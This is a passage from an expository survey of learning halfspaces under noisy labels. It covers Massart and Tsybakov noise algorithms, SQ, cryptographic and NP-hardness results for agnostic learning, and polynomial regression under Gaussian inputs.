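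While the observed error is at least η + ε, a step of size s therefore reduces the squared distance between w and w* by at least 4sε − 4s²/γ² on average. The second term is the square of the maximum update length, 2s/γ. With s = γ²ε/2, the reduction is γ²ε². The squared distance starts at 1 and cannot become negative, so the algorithm should reach a halfspace with error below η + ε within about 1/(γ²ε²) steps.

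The algorithm does not detect when this happens, so it keeps every halfspace it produces and picks the one with the fewest mistakes on a separate test sample. In the theorem, each run uses 16/(γ²ε²) examples, and the run is repeated to make failure unlikely. For γ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 1%, the algorithm needs eight runs of 16 million examples each, plus about 2 million examples for testing.

The table compares the orders of growth, without constants and logarithmic factors. The first row assumes that η stays a fixed distance below 1/2.

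| Learner | Guarantee | Output | Order of n | γ = 0.1, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | opt + ε | Halfspace | 1/(γ²ε) | 10,000 |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2019 | η + ε | List of halfspaces | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 10 trillion |
| *Classification Under Misspecification*, 2020 | η + ε | Halfspace | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 10 billion |
| Perspectron, 2025 | η + ε | Halfspace | 1/(γ²ε²) | 1 million |

The Perspectron matches the best sample size known for efficient algorithms under random flips. The earlier lower bound for random flips also applies to bounded noise, so efficient SQ algorithms cannot avoid the factor 1/ε².

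Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, independently reached the same order. Dividing the leaky-ReLU loss by |w·x| gives the observed error minus η, which is the quantity to minimise, but it is not convex. They instead divide by max(|v·x|, γ/2), where v is the weight vector from the previous step. Because v stays fixed while the algorithm adjusts w, the loss is convex in w. The algorithm replaces v after each gradient step. The resulting updates are nearly the same as the Perspectron's, except that the divisor uses a maximum instead of a sum.

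*Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of update when the data source changes over time. If the distribution shifts by at most Δ per example, the learner's error is about η + Δ^(1/3)/γ, while a learner with unlimited time can reach about opt + Δ^(1/2)/γ. For Δ = one in a million and γ = 0.1, the added terms are 10% and 1%.

A designer who knows more about where the flips occur can get a better guarantee than η + ε. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also consider a bound on the flip probability that falls with distance from the target's boundary according to a known formula. The error is then at most ε plus the average of this bound, rather than ε plus its maximum, but the sample size rises to about 1/(γ²ε⁴).

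### Evidence that opt + ε is out of reach

No learner can guarantee error below η in every case, because opt may equal η. The open question after 2019 was whether an efficient learner could do much better than η when opt is far below it.

If opt is small enough, an efficient algorithm can draw many batches of examples and learn from one that happens to contain no wrong labels. In the 1% case with 100 coordinates, about one in 55 batches of 1,000 examples is clean. Linear programming on a clean batch gives an error of roughly 10%, ignoring constants, and a test on fresh data identifies the successful batch. With 1,000 coordinates, the batch must be ten times as large, and only about one in 10¹⁷ is clean. Nasser and Tiegel (2022) note in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that this approach takes polynomial time when opt is at most of order (log N)/N.

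For larger values of opt, four results show hardness instead. Three of them, from *Classification Under Misspecification*, Diakonikolas and Kane, and Nasser and Tiegel, are lower bounds for SQ algorithms and need no unproven assumption. The fourth, from *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022), covers all polynomial-time algorithms but depends on a cryptographic assumption. All four apply to both proper and improper learners. In the table, "tiny" means that opt can be as small as 2^(−(log N)^a) for any fixed a below 1, and c is an unspecified positive constant.

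| Result | Algorithms covered | Error ruled out | Size of opt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Classification Under Misspecification* | Efficient SQ | opt plus a term that vanishes as N grows | Within a factor of 2 of η |
| Diakonikolas and Kane | Efficient SQ | Below cη | Tiny |
| Nasser and Tiegel | Efficient SQ | Below η, except by a negligible amount | Tiny |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2022 | All polynomial-time, if learning with errors is hard | Below cη | Tiny |

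The first bound comes from an observation about correlations. For any function G with values ±1,

E[y·G(x)] = E[(1 − 2η(x)) · f(x)G(x)].

The factor 1 − 2η(x) has the same effect as making noisy inputs rarer, so the correlation equals, up to a constant, the one the learner would measure with clean labels and a different input distribution. Earlier work had shown that algorithms restricted to such correlations cannot efficiently learn halfspaces under every distribution, and the paper uses this to prove its bound. The result does not rule out a guarantee such as 2·opt + ε, which the later bounds exclude.

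Nasser and Tiegel's hard case has the same form as the 1% case, since every flip probability is either 0 or η. A label is positive with probability 1 − η and otherwise negative. The inputs look Gaussian in every direction except one, which the learner does not know. Along this hidden direction, positive examples lie in thin, evenly spaced strips. Near the centre, the negative examples lie in strips shifted slightly to one side, so an input's position determines its label. Far from the centre, the two sets of strips coincide, and an input there has a negative label with probability η.

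The target labels the shifted strips negative and everything else positive, so it is wrong only far from the centre, where few inputs lie. It is not a halfspace in the original coordinates, but a polynomial can express it. Adding products of coordinates to the input, as in the spam filter example, turns the polynomial into a halfspace over the longer input.

Both sets of strips resemble a Gaussian so closely that an efficient SQ algorithm cannot find the hidden direction. Without that direction, the labels seem unrelated to the inputs, and the best strategy is always to predict "positive", which has error η. If η = 0.4 and labels can be flipped on at most 1% of the inputs, opt is at most 0.4%, but no efficient SQ algorithm can guarantee an error noticeably below 40% once N is large enough.

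The same construction shows that Tsybakov noise is even harder when nothing is assumed about the inputs. For any fixed α below 1, efficient SQ algorithms cannot guarantee an error noticeably below 1/2, even when opt is tiny. Tsybakov's condition permits flip probabilities very close to 1/2 on a small enough share of inputs, which is enough to construct the hard case.

The SQ bounds cover every algorithm described in this section, but not methods like Gaussian elimination. The cryptographic result addresses this limitation by starting from learning with errors, the relative of noisy parity mentioned earlier. In this problem, an algorithm receives random vectors x of n whole numbers modulo q, each with a number y. It must decide whether every y equals s·x plus a small random error, modulo q, for the same secret vector s, or every y is completely random.

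Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that, for any β below 1, no algorithm running in time 2^O(n^β) can do this with even a very small advantage over guessing. Here q is at most polynomial in n, and the errors are of order √n. This is stronger than assuming the problem takes more than polynomial time, but cryptographers widely believe it. The fastest known algorithm for a closely related lattice problem takes time 2^O(n).

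The proof turns these samples into labelled examples by keeping only those whose y falls in chosen ranges. If there is a secret vector, the new examples resemble Diakonikolas and Kane's hard case, in which a halfspace with bounded noise produces the labels. If y is random, the new labels are nearly independent of the inputs, and no hypothesis has error much below η. A learner that reaches a much smaller error whenever opt is tiny would therefore distinguish the two cases.

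The small errors in y blur the edges of the strips, so both labels would be equally likely at some inputs, which bounded noise does not allow. Cutting gaps in the regions that hold negative examples removes this overlap.

The cryptographic bound is weaker than Nasser and Tiegel's in one respect. Because c may be small, it does not rule out an algorithm outside the SQ model that reaches an error of, say, η/2 when opt is tiny, though no such algorithm is known. In November 2026, *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* still gave η + ε as the error that efficient algorithms reach, and stated that efficient SQ algorithms cannot close the gap to opt + ε.

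The three later hardness results use specially constructed input distributions, but the bound in *Classification Under Misspecification* holds even when the inputs are uniformly random bits. But if the inputs are Gaussian, algorithms can reach opt + ε in polynomial time for halfspaces through the origin. For general halfspaces, *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) gives a slower, quasi-polynomial algorithm.

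## Arbitrary labels: why opt + ε is hard to compute

Even with no restriction on labels or inputs, a sample of order d/ε² contains enough information to reach opt + ε. For halfspaces in 100 dimensions and ε = 1%, that is about a million examples, ignoring constants. ERM, which picks the halfspace with the fewest mistakes on the sample, would meet the guarantee, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently.

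In the plane, a computer can find the best line by testing the line through each pair of data points, because we can shift and rotate the best line until it passes through two points without changing its predictions on the others. With 10,000 points, there are about 50 million pairs. In 100 dimensions, the boundary passes through 100 points, and a million points contain about 10⁴⁴² sets of 100.

### Minimising mistakes is NP-hard

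Johnson and Preparata proved in 1978 that finding the best halfspace for arbitrary labels is NP-hard, according to *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017). A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

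A short argument shows why. Suppose a museum wants to post guards at the junctions of its corridors so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. Finding the smallest number of guards is the vertex cover problem, a classic NP-hard problem. To turn it into a learning problem, give each junction its own coordinate and build a sample from three kinds of examples:

- the input with no 1s, labelled positive
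- for each corridor, the input with 1s at its two junctions, labelled positive
- for each junction, the input with a single 1 there, labelled negative.

Repeating the positive examples enough times ensures that the best halfspace gets all of them right. For a corridor between the first two junctions, the inputs 00 and 11 are positive, and 10 and 01 are negative (all other coordinates are 0). Opposite corners of this square have the same label, so no halfspace gets all four right. The best halfspace must therefore get the negative example wrong for at least one end of every corridor, and guards at all the junctions it gets wrong would cover the museum.

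Conversely, any set of guards that covers the museum gives a halfspace that is wrong only on the guarded junctions. Guarded junctions get weight 1, unguarded junctions get weight −1, and the threshold is −1/2. The minimum number of mistakes therefore equals the minimum number of guards. For example, three corridors that form a triangle need two guards, so the best halfspace makes two mistakes.

An efficient proper agnostic learner would solve the same problem. Suppose it draws its data at random from any given sample of n examples, with ε = 1/(2n). Error rates on the sample are multiples of 1/n, so a halfspace whose error rate is within ε of the minimum must achieve the minimum.

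If randomized algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems efficiently, then among the classes of formulas that ten Cate considers, only those limited to single variables, their negations and constants have efficient proper agnostic learners. For the class of all Boolean functions, ERM is easy because it just takes the majority label at each input. But that class has VC dimension 2^N, so learning it requires exponentially many examples in N.

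### An agnostic learner for ANDs would learn DNF formulas

The link that Kearns, Schapire and Sellie found between single ANDs and ORs of ANDs was an early sign that opt + ε is hard to compute, and it also applies to improper learners. An OR of ANDs is called a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), and its ANDs are called terms.

The earlier derivation assumed a target that is positive on half of all inputs. More generally, let the target f have s terms and be positive with probability p. Some term is then true with probability at least p/s, and never when f is negative, so its error is at most p − p/s. The empty AND, which is always true, has error 1 − p. The first bound rises with p and the second falls. They meet at p = s/(2s − 1), where both equal 1/2 − 1/(4s − 2). Therefore, whatever the input distribution,

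opt ≤ 1/2 − 1/(4s − 2).

For a formula with 50 terms, this is about 49.5%. The labels contain no noise, but no single AND can account for the other 49 terms, so a learner that competes with ANDs has to treat their effect as arbitrary errors.

If ε is half of that advantage, the agnostic learner's hypothesis has error at most 1/2 − 1/(8s − 4), or about 49.75% for 50 terms.

Boosting then combines these weak hypotheses into an accurate one. If every hypothesis beats chance by γ under the current weights, AdaBoost's vote is wrong on at most a fraction e^(−2γ²T) of the sample after T rounds. With γ = 1/396, it takes about 361,000 rounds to bring this bound below 1%, but the number of rounds grows only like s². The agnostic learner must be distribution-free because AdaBoost chooses the weights.

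The same argument applies to halfspaces. An AND of k bits is the halfspace x₁ + … + x_k ≥ k, and an AND with negated bits is also a halfspace. The best halfspace therefore does at least as well as the best AND, so an efficient agnostic learner for halfspaces would also learn DNF formulas.

Efficient DNF learning has been a goal since Valiant's 1984 paper, and Servedio described it as unsolved in November 2025. A 2016 result by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, which Servedio reports, is evidence that no efficient algorithm exists. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell certain random logical formulas, which are almost surely unsatisfiable, from satisfiable ones. Under this assumption, DNF formulas are hard to learn once the number of terms grows faster than log N. The same assumption directly implies that ANDs and halfspaces are hard to learn agnostically.

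Slower agnostic learners for ANDs do exist. A method of Kalai and colleagues, with a later refinement, takes time N^O(√(N log(1/ε))). For N = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10³⁰ steps, ignoring the constant in the exponent. But by Hoeffding's inequality, ERM needs only about 23,000 examples for the same N and ε, with δ = 0.01.

### Even 51% accuracy is hard for a halfspace

The vertex cover argument leaves open whether a learner could efficiently find a halfspace that is only slightly worse than the best one. Early hardness results still allowed for this. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) traces a series of improvements to those results, ending with a proof that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 84/85 of the best halfspace's accuracy. If the best halfspace gets 99% of the labels right, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than about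 97.8%.

In 2006 two groups independently lowered the limit to 50%. For every constant ε above 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that gets a fraction 1/2 + ε of the labels right, even when some halfspace gets 1 − ε right. So if a halfspace fits 99% of the labels, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find one that fits 51%, assuming P ≠ NP. Nobody can lower the limit further, because either "always positive" or "always negative" is right on at least half the examples. The proof in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, by Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues, needs real-valued inputs, while Guruswami and Raghavendra's proof also works when the inputs are bits.

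The 2010 paper strengthened this result by showing that the problem stays NP-hard even when a single AND fits a fraction 1 − ε of the labels. For example, the rule "contains 'prize' and does not contain 'meeting'" might fit 99% of a spam filter's data, yet finding a halfspace with 51% accuracy would still be hard in the worst case.

The proof uses ORs, which become ANDs when 0 and 1 are swapped in both inputs and labels. Each example contains a table of bits. In a positive example, almost every column contains at least one 1. In a negative example, almost every column is all zeros, but a few columns contain many 1s. The OR of any one column therefore predicts the label almost perfectly.

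Each bit can still have the same average in both kinds of column. Suppose each column has 100 bits. A positive column has a single 1 in a random place, while a negative column is all zeros with probability 99% and all ones otherwise. Every bit is 1 with probability 1% under either label. The actual construction also matches the averages of products of up to four bits. If a halfspace spreads its weight over many columns, its total score is a sum of many small independent contributions. By a version of the central limit theorem, that total has almost the same distribution under both labels.

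A halfspace must therefore concentrate its weight on a few columns to beat guessing. The table's rows correspond to the variables of an NP-hard constraint problem, and its columns correspond to their possible values. The largest weights therefore give a partial solution that is NP-hard to find.

The problem remains hard when the learner may output somewhat richer hypotheses. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* extends the 2006 result to hypotheses that take the sign of a polynomial of any fixed degree. *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces* (Ghoshal and Saket, 2019) covers any function of a fixed number of halfspaces, including a neural network with a fixed number of threshold units in its first layer. This second result also holds when a single AND fits almost all the labels.

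### Why hardness for proper learners is not enough

A problem can be NP-hard for proper learners and easy for improper ones. PAC learning of DNF formulas with three terms is an example. Servedio shows that a proper learner could decide whether a graph's vertices can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two of the same colour, which is NP-hard. But the distributive law turns an OR of three ANDs into an AND of ORs, each with one literal from each term:

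(a ∧ b) ∨ c ∨ d = (a ∨ c ∨ d) ∧ (b ∨ c ∨ d).

With 100 variables, there are at most 8 million such ORs. An improper learner can treat each one as a new input bit and run the ordinary clean-label algorithm for ANDs in polynomial time, so the problem is hard only when the answer must be written as three terms.

The same might have been true of halfspaces with arbitrary labels. The museum argument, for example, fails for improper learners. A learner that draws its data from a fixed sample can memorise that sample and output a lookup table. The table satisfies the guarantee because it makes no mistakes, but it does not show where to post the guards.

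A proof that rules out improper learners must use data that a learner cannot memorise. In *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, Daniely (2015) considers the unlikely possibility that P ≠ NP alone could yield such a proof without a dramatic breakthrough in complexity theory. The known proofs instead assume that a more specific problem is hard, usually one with randomly generated instances.

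### Hardness for every efficient learner

Earlier results for improper learners ruled out only the exact guarantee of opt + ε. For instance, Kalai and colleagues showed that an efficient agnostic learner for halfspaces would solve noisy parity, but an efficient guarantee of 1.001·opt + ε remained possible. Daniely showed that no efficient learner can guarantee any constant multiple of opt, under an assumption about random XOR formulas.

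An XOR formula is a list of equations, each of which fixes the parity of K out of N bits. If the equations are random and numerous, every assignment of the bits satisfies only about half of them. The task is to distinguish such a list from one where some assignment satisfies all but a small fraction of the equations. If an assignment satisfies every equation, Gaussian elimination finds it. When a constant fraction of the equations are wrong, the best algorithms Daniely cites need about N^(K/2) equations. The assumption is that the task stays hard with N^(c√K log K) equations, for some constant c and every K.

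The proof turns each equation into an input and its required parity into a label. If the equations are random, the labels are coin flips, and an efficient learner almost certainly can't fit many more than half of them. For example, a learner that uses at most 10,000 bits of data and randomness can output at most 2^10,000 different hypotheses. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given hypothesis has error below 45% on 2 million coin-flip labels is at most e^(−10,000). The chance that any of the hypotheses does is therefore below e^(−3,000). So if the learner's hypothesis does much better than chance, the equations were almost certainly not random.

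The proof still needs to show that a halfspace fits the labels when some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations. A parity of 100 bits depends only on how many of them are 1. For random bits, this number is between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time, and a polynomial of degree 20 can match the parity at all 21 of those values. After the learner adds products of up to 20 coordinates to the input, the polynomial becomes a halfspace. In general, the degree only has to grow like √K·log K, which keeps the number of new coordinates manageable. The first step in the proof is to check that the equations look random enough for this approximation to work. Replacing single equations with majority votes of several makes opt as small as desired.

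An efficient agnostic learner would therefore solve the XOR problem. Daniely concludes that, for any constant c and any fixed positive bound on opt, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of at most 1/2 − 1/N^c. Under a stronger version of the assumption, in which K grows with N, this holds even as opt shrinks towards zero.

Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz based earlier hardness results on a broader assumption about random constraints, but Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted that assumption about a year later. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, instead assumes that no subexponential-time algorithm can approximate the length of the shortest nonzero vector in every lattice. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The assumption requires only some lattices to be hard, whereas Daniely needs random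 XOR formulas to be hard. Lattice-based encryption also depends on such problems being hard.

The construction resembles Nasser and Tiegel's hard case for bounded noise, with strips of positive and negative examples along a hidden direction, but here the negative strips lie halfway between the positive ones even far from the centre. A polynomial that changes sign between neighbouring strips near the centre labels those strips correctly. Farther out it predicts "positive" everywhere, so it is wrong on all the negative strips there. Bounded noise does not allow labels that always contradict the target, but arbitrary labels can, so both labels can be equally common overall. An efficient learner that cannot find the hidden direction then does no better than a coin flip.

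The table compares the results. In the last two rows, c is a constant and a can be any constant between 0 and 1.

| Result | Assumption | Hypotheses excluded | Error ruled out | Size of opt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Preparata, 1978 | P ≠ NP | Halfspaces | Exactly opt | Not restricted |
| Guruswami and Raghavendra; Feldman and colleagues, 2006 | P ≠ NP | Halfspaces | Any constant below 1/2 | Any constant above 0 |
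| Feldman and colleagues, 2010 | P ≠ NP | Halfspaces | Any constant below 1/2 | Any constant above 0, even for the best AND |
| Ghoshal and Saket | P ≠ NP | Functions of a fixed number of halfspaces | Any constant below 1/2 | Any constant above 0, even for the best AND |
| Daniely | Random XOR formulas are hard | All efficient ones | 1/2 − 1/N^c | Any constant above 0, or 2^(−(log N)^a) under the stronger version |
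| Tiegel | Lattice problems are hard in the worst case | All efficient ones | 1/2 − 1/N^c | About e^(−(log N)^a) |

The smallest values of opt in the last two rows tend to zero, but more slowly than 1/N^c for any c. If opt is much smaller, at most of order (log N)/N, an efficient learner can beat chance by looking for a clean batch, as under bounded noise. For values of opt between these two ranges, neither the algorithms nor the hardness results establish whether an efficient learner can beat chance.

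### Why halfspaces still work on ordinary data

Each of these theorems rules out an efficient algorithm that succeeds on every distribution, but many individual datasets may still be easy. For example, the smallest set of guards is easy to find in a museum whose corridors never form a loop. We can start at any dead end, post a guard at the other end of that corridor, remove all the corridors this guard covers, and repeat.

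The distributions in the proofs are also very unusual. In Tiegel's construction, all N coordinates are products of numbers from a set of only slightly more than log N, and the labels alternate along a secret direction. Nothing suggests that the word counts of real messages have this structure. If they did, switching to a large neural network would not help, because the results for improper learners cover every hypothesis that a computer can find and evaluate in polynomial time.

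Users can also check whether a particular halfspace is good. A spam filter that is wrong on 3% of a large test sample has an error within about 3 percentage points of opt, whatever opt is, so the user needs no guarantee in advance. The hardness results matter more when training goes badly. If the filter is wrong on 45% of the test sample, then in the worst case no efficient method can tell whether some halfspace has an error of only 1% or none does better than the filter.

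Daniely extends the hardness result to data where some halfspace classifies all but a small fraction of examples correctly with a margin, provided the margin may shrink polynomially as N grows. A margin alone therefore does not explain the practical success. Restricting the inputs helps much more. When the inputs are uniformly random bits, Kalai and colleagues reach opt + ε for halfspaces in polynomial time for any fixed ε, even with arbitrary labels.

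## Known input distributions: polynomial regression and its running time

The algorithm of Kalai and colleagues handles arbitrary labels when the inputs are uniformly random bits or Gaussian. It fits a polynomial instead of solving the much harder problem of finding a halfspace, and it reaches error opt + ε in time N^O(1/ε²).

### L1 polynomial regression

A halfspace jumps from −1 to +1 at its boundary, and no polynomial can reproduce the jump exactly. But a polynomial can come close to both values on most inputs, provided that we know where most inputs lie. The algorithm takes a sample and a degree r, and has two steps:

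1. Find the polynomial p of degree at most r that minimises the average of |p(x) − y| over the sample.
2. Choose the cutoff t between −1 and 1 for which the rule "predict +1 when p(x) ≥ t" makes the fewest mistakes on the sample, and output that rule.

The learner first solves a linear program. It expands each input into all products of up to r coordinates, as in the spam filter with word pairs, so that p is a weighted sum of these products. Each example gets an extra variable e with −e ≤ p(x) − y ≤ e, and the program minimises the sum of these variables. The "L1" in the method's name refers to the absolute difference |p(x) − y|.

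To prove the guarantee, suppose that for every c in C there is a polynomial p* of degree at most r whose average distance from c, E|p*(x) − c(x)|, is at most ε. Let c be the best member of C. The difference |c(x) − y| is 2 when c mispredicts the label and 0 otherwise, so its average is 2·opt. Apart from sampling error,

average |p − y| ≤ average |p* − y| ≤ average |c − y| + average |p* − c| ≤ 2·opt + ε.

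The first inequality holds because p minimises the average, and the second is the triangle inequality.

If the cutoff t is drawn uniformly at random from the interval between −1 and 1, the rule can be wrong on an example only if t falls between p(x) and y. If p(x) = 0.4 and y = +1, t must fall between 0.4 and 1, which has probability 0.6/2 = 0.3. In general, the probability is at most |p(x) − y|/2, so a random cutoff has an expected error of at most half of 2·opt + ε, or opt + ε/2. The best cutoff does at least as well. A sample of size polynomial in N^r/ε keeps the sampling error below the remaining ε/2.

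The proof holds for any labels, which affect the bound only through opt. The input distribution matters because p* must be close to c on average over it.

### Why squared error is not good enough

Minimising the average of (p(x) − y)² would be simpler, because ordinary least squares needs no linear program, but an adversary can use a few wrong labels to pull a least-squares polynomial far from the best halfspace. Flipping one label changes |p(x) − y| by at most 2, while it changes the squared difference by 4|p(x)|, which can be large. When p(x) = 3, for example, flipping the label from +1 to −1 raises the absolute difference from 2 to 4 but the squared difference from 4 to 16.

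The proof also loses its coefficient of 1. Squares don't obey the triangle inequality, only the weaker

(a − c)² ≤ 2(a − b)² + 2(b − c)².

Since (c(x) − y)² is 4 wherever c is wrong, the first term on the right contributes 2 × 4·opt, which gives the 8·opt in the earlier bound of 8·opt + ε.

### The degree and the exponent

For Gaussian inputs, the degree does not depend on N, because w·x is a one-dimensional standard Gaussian for every unit vector w. A one-variable polynomial that approximates the jump therefore works for every halfspace with the same threshold.

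Kalai and colleagues proved that a degree of order 1/ε⁴ is enough. They bounded the root-mean-square distance between the polynomial and the halfspace, which shrinks only as r^(−1/4), where r is the degree, so a distance of 0.1 requires a degree of order 10,000. But the regression proof only requires the average absolute distance to be small. Diakonikolas, Kane and Nelson showed in 2010 that a degree of order 1/ε² is enough for that, and a result of Ganzburg's implies that no lower order is. The running time is therefore N^O(1/ε²).

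The running time is polynomial in N for any fixed ε, but the exponent is large. For N = 100 and ε = 0.1, a polynomial of degree exactly 1/ε² = 100 would have about 9 × 10⁵⁸ coefficients. Even with ε = 0.3 and degree 11, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁴. With unlimited time, a learner would need only about 10,000 examples for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants.

Kalai and colleagues also proved that a degree independent of N is enough when the input distribution is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is a concave function. The Gaussian and the uniform distribution on any convex body are both log-concave.

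### Gaussian surface area

Regression works for any class that low-degree polynomials can approximate. Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026), in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*, bound the necessary degree using a single geometric quantity, the Gaussian surface area Γ, which measures how much boundary a rule has where inputs are common. To define Γ for a rule f, we thicken the region where f is positive by a small distance δ, divide the Gaussian probability of the added layer by δ, and take the limit as δ shrinks to zero. For a halfspace whose boundary lies at distance t from the origin, Γ is e^(−t²/2)/√(2π), which is never more than 0.4.

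They prove that a degree of order Γ²·log(1/ε)/ε² is enough. The proof first smooths f, replacing f(x) with the average of f over the random points

ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·Z,

where Z is a fresh Gaussian input and ρ is slightly below 1. Smoothing has little effect far from the boundary and turns the jump into a slope. The average distance between f and its smoothed version is twice the probability that f gives different labels to an input and its randomly shifted copy. A short boundary makes this unlikely, and the distance is at most 2√π·√(1 − ρ)·Γ.

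The proof then writes the smoothed function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family that is uncorrelated under the Gaussian distribution. Smoothing multiplies each term of degree k by ρᵏ, so the high-degree terms almost vanish. Dropping every term above degree r leaves a polynomial p with

E|f(x) − p(x)| ≤ 2√π·√(1 − ρ)·Γ + ρ^(r+1).

Setting 1 − ρ = ε²/(16πΓ²) makes the first term ε/2, and a degree of 16πΓ²·ln(2/ε)/ε² reduces the second to ε/2. For a halfspace through the origin and ε = 0.1, ρ is 0.99875 and the degree is about 2,400. A polynomial of that degree in N = 100 variables has about 10¹⁸¹ coefficients.

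The table gives the degree for several classes, up to constant factors and, in the last two columns, logarithmic factors in 1/ε and k. The running time is N raised to a multiple of the degree. A polynomial threshold function labels an input by the sign of a polynomial.

| Class | Γ at most of order | Earlier upper bound | Pesenti and colleagues | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | 1 | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
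| Polynomial threshold functions of degree k | k | k²/ε⁴ | k²/ε² | k²/ε² |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | √(log k) | (log k)/ε⁴ | (log k)/ε² | √(log k)/ε |
| Convex sets | N^(1/4) | √N/ε⁴ | √N/ε² | Not given |

The polynomials that Klivans and colleagues use against corrupted inputs are low-degree approximations of the same kind.

### Producing a halfspace

Regression is improper because its output is a polynomial with a cutoff. Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, fit the polynomial with a logistic loss and a penalty for varying in many directions. They use it only to find the few directions in which it changes most, then search the halfspaces whose weight vectors combine those directions.

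For halfspaces, this takes time

N^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5),

so the dependence on N is the same as for improper regression. The best earlier proper learner had 1/ε⁴ in the exponent of N. The method also gives the first efficient proper learner for arbitrary combinations of a fixed number of halfspaces.

### Matching lower bounds

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* that no SQ algorithm can do much better than regression. If every polynomial of degree below r has an average distance of at least 2ε from a halfspace f, linear programming duality gives a function g, with values between −1 and 1, that is uncorrelated with all those polynomials but has a correlation of at least 2ε with f.

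In the hard case, g varies only along an unknown direction, and each label is positive with probability (1 + g)/2. The halfspace f in that direction has error at most 1/2 − ε, but without the direction, the labels look like coin tosses. An SQ algorithm can detect the difference only with a tolerance of about N^(−Ω(r)) or a number of queries exponential in some power of N. Since r is of order 1/ε² for halfspaces, the lower bound is N^Ω(1/ε²), as long as ε is at least a certain negative power of N. In these hard cases opt is close to 1/2, so even the best halfspace is only slightly more accurate than guessing.

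Cryptographic results extend part of this bound to all algorithms. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, assume that the learning with errors problem takes nearly exponential time to solve. Under this assumption, they show that for any constant c > 0, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee opt + 1/(log N)^(1/2+c) for halfspaces with Gaussian inputs.

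Their proof compares two parallel halfspaces, so at least one boundary must miss the origin. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the hardness result to halfspaces through the origin. In its construction, the labels alternate in strips along a secret direction. The Gaussian density falls with distance from the origin, so each strip on the positive side has slightly more probability than the next one out, and a halfspace through the origin does slightly better than guessing. Regression takes polynomial time only when ε is constant, so it remains open what polynomial-time learners can achieve for ε between a constant and about 1/√(log N).

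On uniformly random bits, regression also takes time N^O(1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Kalai and colleagues showed that a much smaller exponent would give a faster algorithm for noisy parity. The parity of 100 bits agrees with their majority vote, which is a halfspace, on about 54% of inputs, because the two always agree when exactly 50 bits are 1 and agree half the time otherwise. To test whether a bit belongs to the target parity, one can delete it from every input and run the agnostic learner. If the bit belongs, the labels are random given the remaining bits, and no hypothesis beats 50%. If it doesn't, the majority vote still matches the labels slightly more than half the time, so the learner will find a rule that beats guessing.

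For a parity of k bits, the advantage is of order 1/√k, so 1/ε² can be of order N. A learner whose exponent grew like 1/ε^1.9 would solve noisy parity in time 2^O(N^0.95·log N), faster than the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, which takes 2^O(N/log N).

### Bounded noise with Gaussian inputs

Structured noise makes the problem much easier. Without an assumption about the inputs, known efficient algorithms for bounded noise reach only η + ε. With such an assumption, Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions*, recover the target to true error ε in time polynomial in N, 1/ε and 1/(1 − 2η), provided its boundary passes through the origin. Under bounded noise, the excess error is never more than the true error, so their algorithm also achieves opt + ε.

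The inputs must have mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, but they don't have to be Gaussian. In every two-dimensional projection, the density must have an upper bound everywhere and a positive lower bound near the origin, and large values must be rare. All log-concave distributions meet these conditions after centring and rescaling. For them, the algorithm needs about N/ε⁴ examples at a fixed η, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is a million when N = 100 and ε = 0.1.

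The algorithm runs gradient descent on a smoothed count of mistakes, in which an S-shaped curve replaces the jump from 0 to 1. The paper proves that, under the conditions above, any weight vector with a nearly zero gradient is close to the target, so gradient descent does not stop at a poor solution even though the loss is not convex. The gradient depends mainly on inputs near the current boundary. If that boundary is tilted away from the target's, most labels there contribute to turning it back, and the density conditions ensure there are enough such inputs. Without these conditions, every loss function has cases where gradient descent can stop far from the target.

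### General halfspaces and Tsybakov noise

A halfspace whose boundary does not pass through the origin is harder to learn. The usual fix, which worked for the leaky-ReLU algorithm, is to add a coordinate fixed at 1 to every input so that the boundary passes through the origin. But the enlarged inputs are not Gaussian, so guarantees that assume Gaussian inputs no longer apply.

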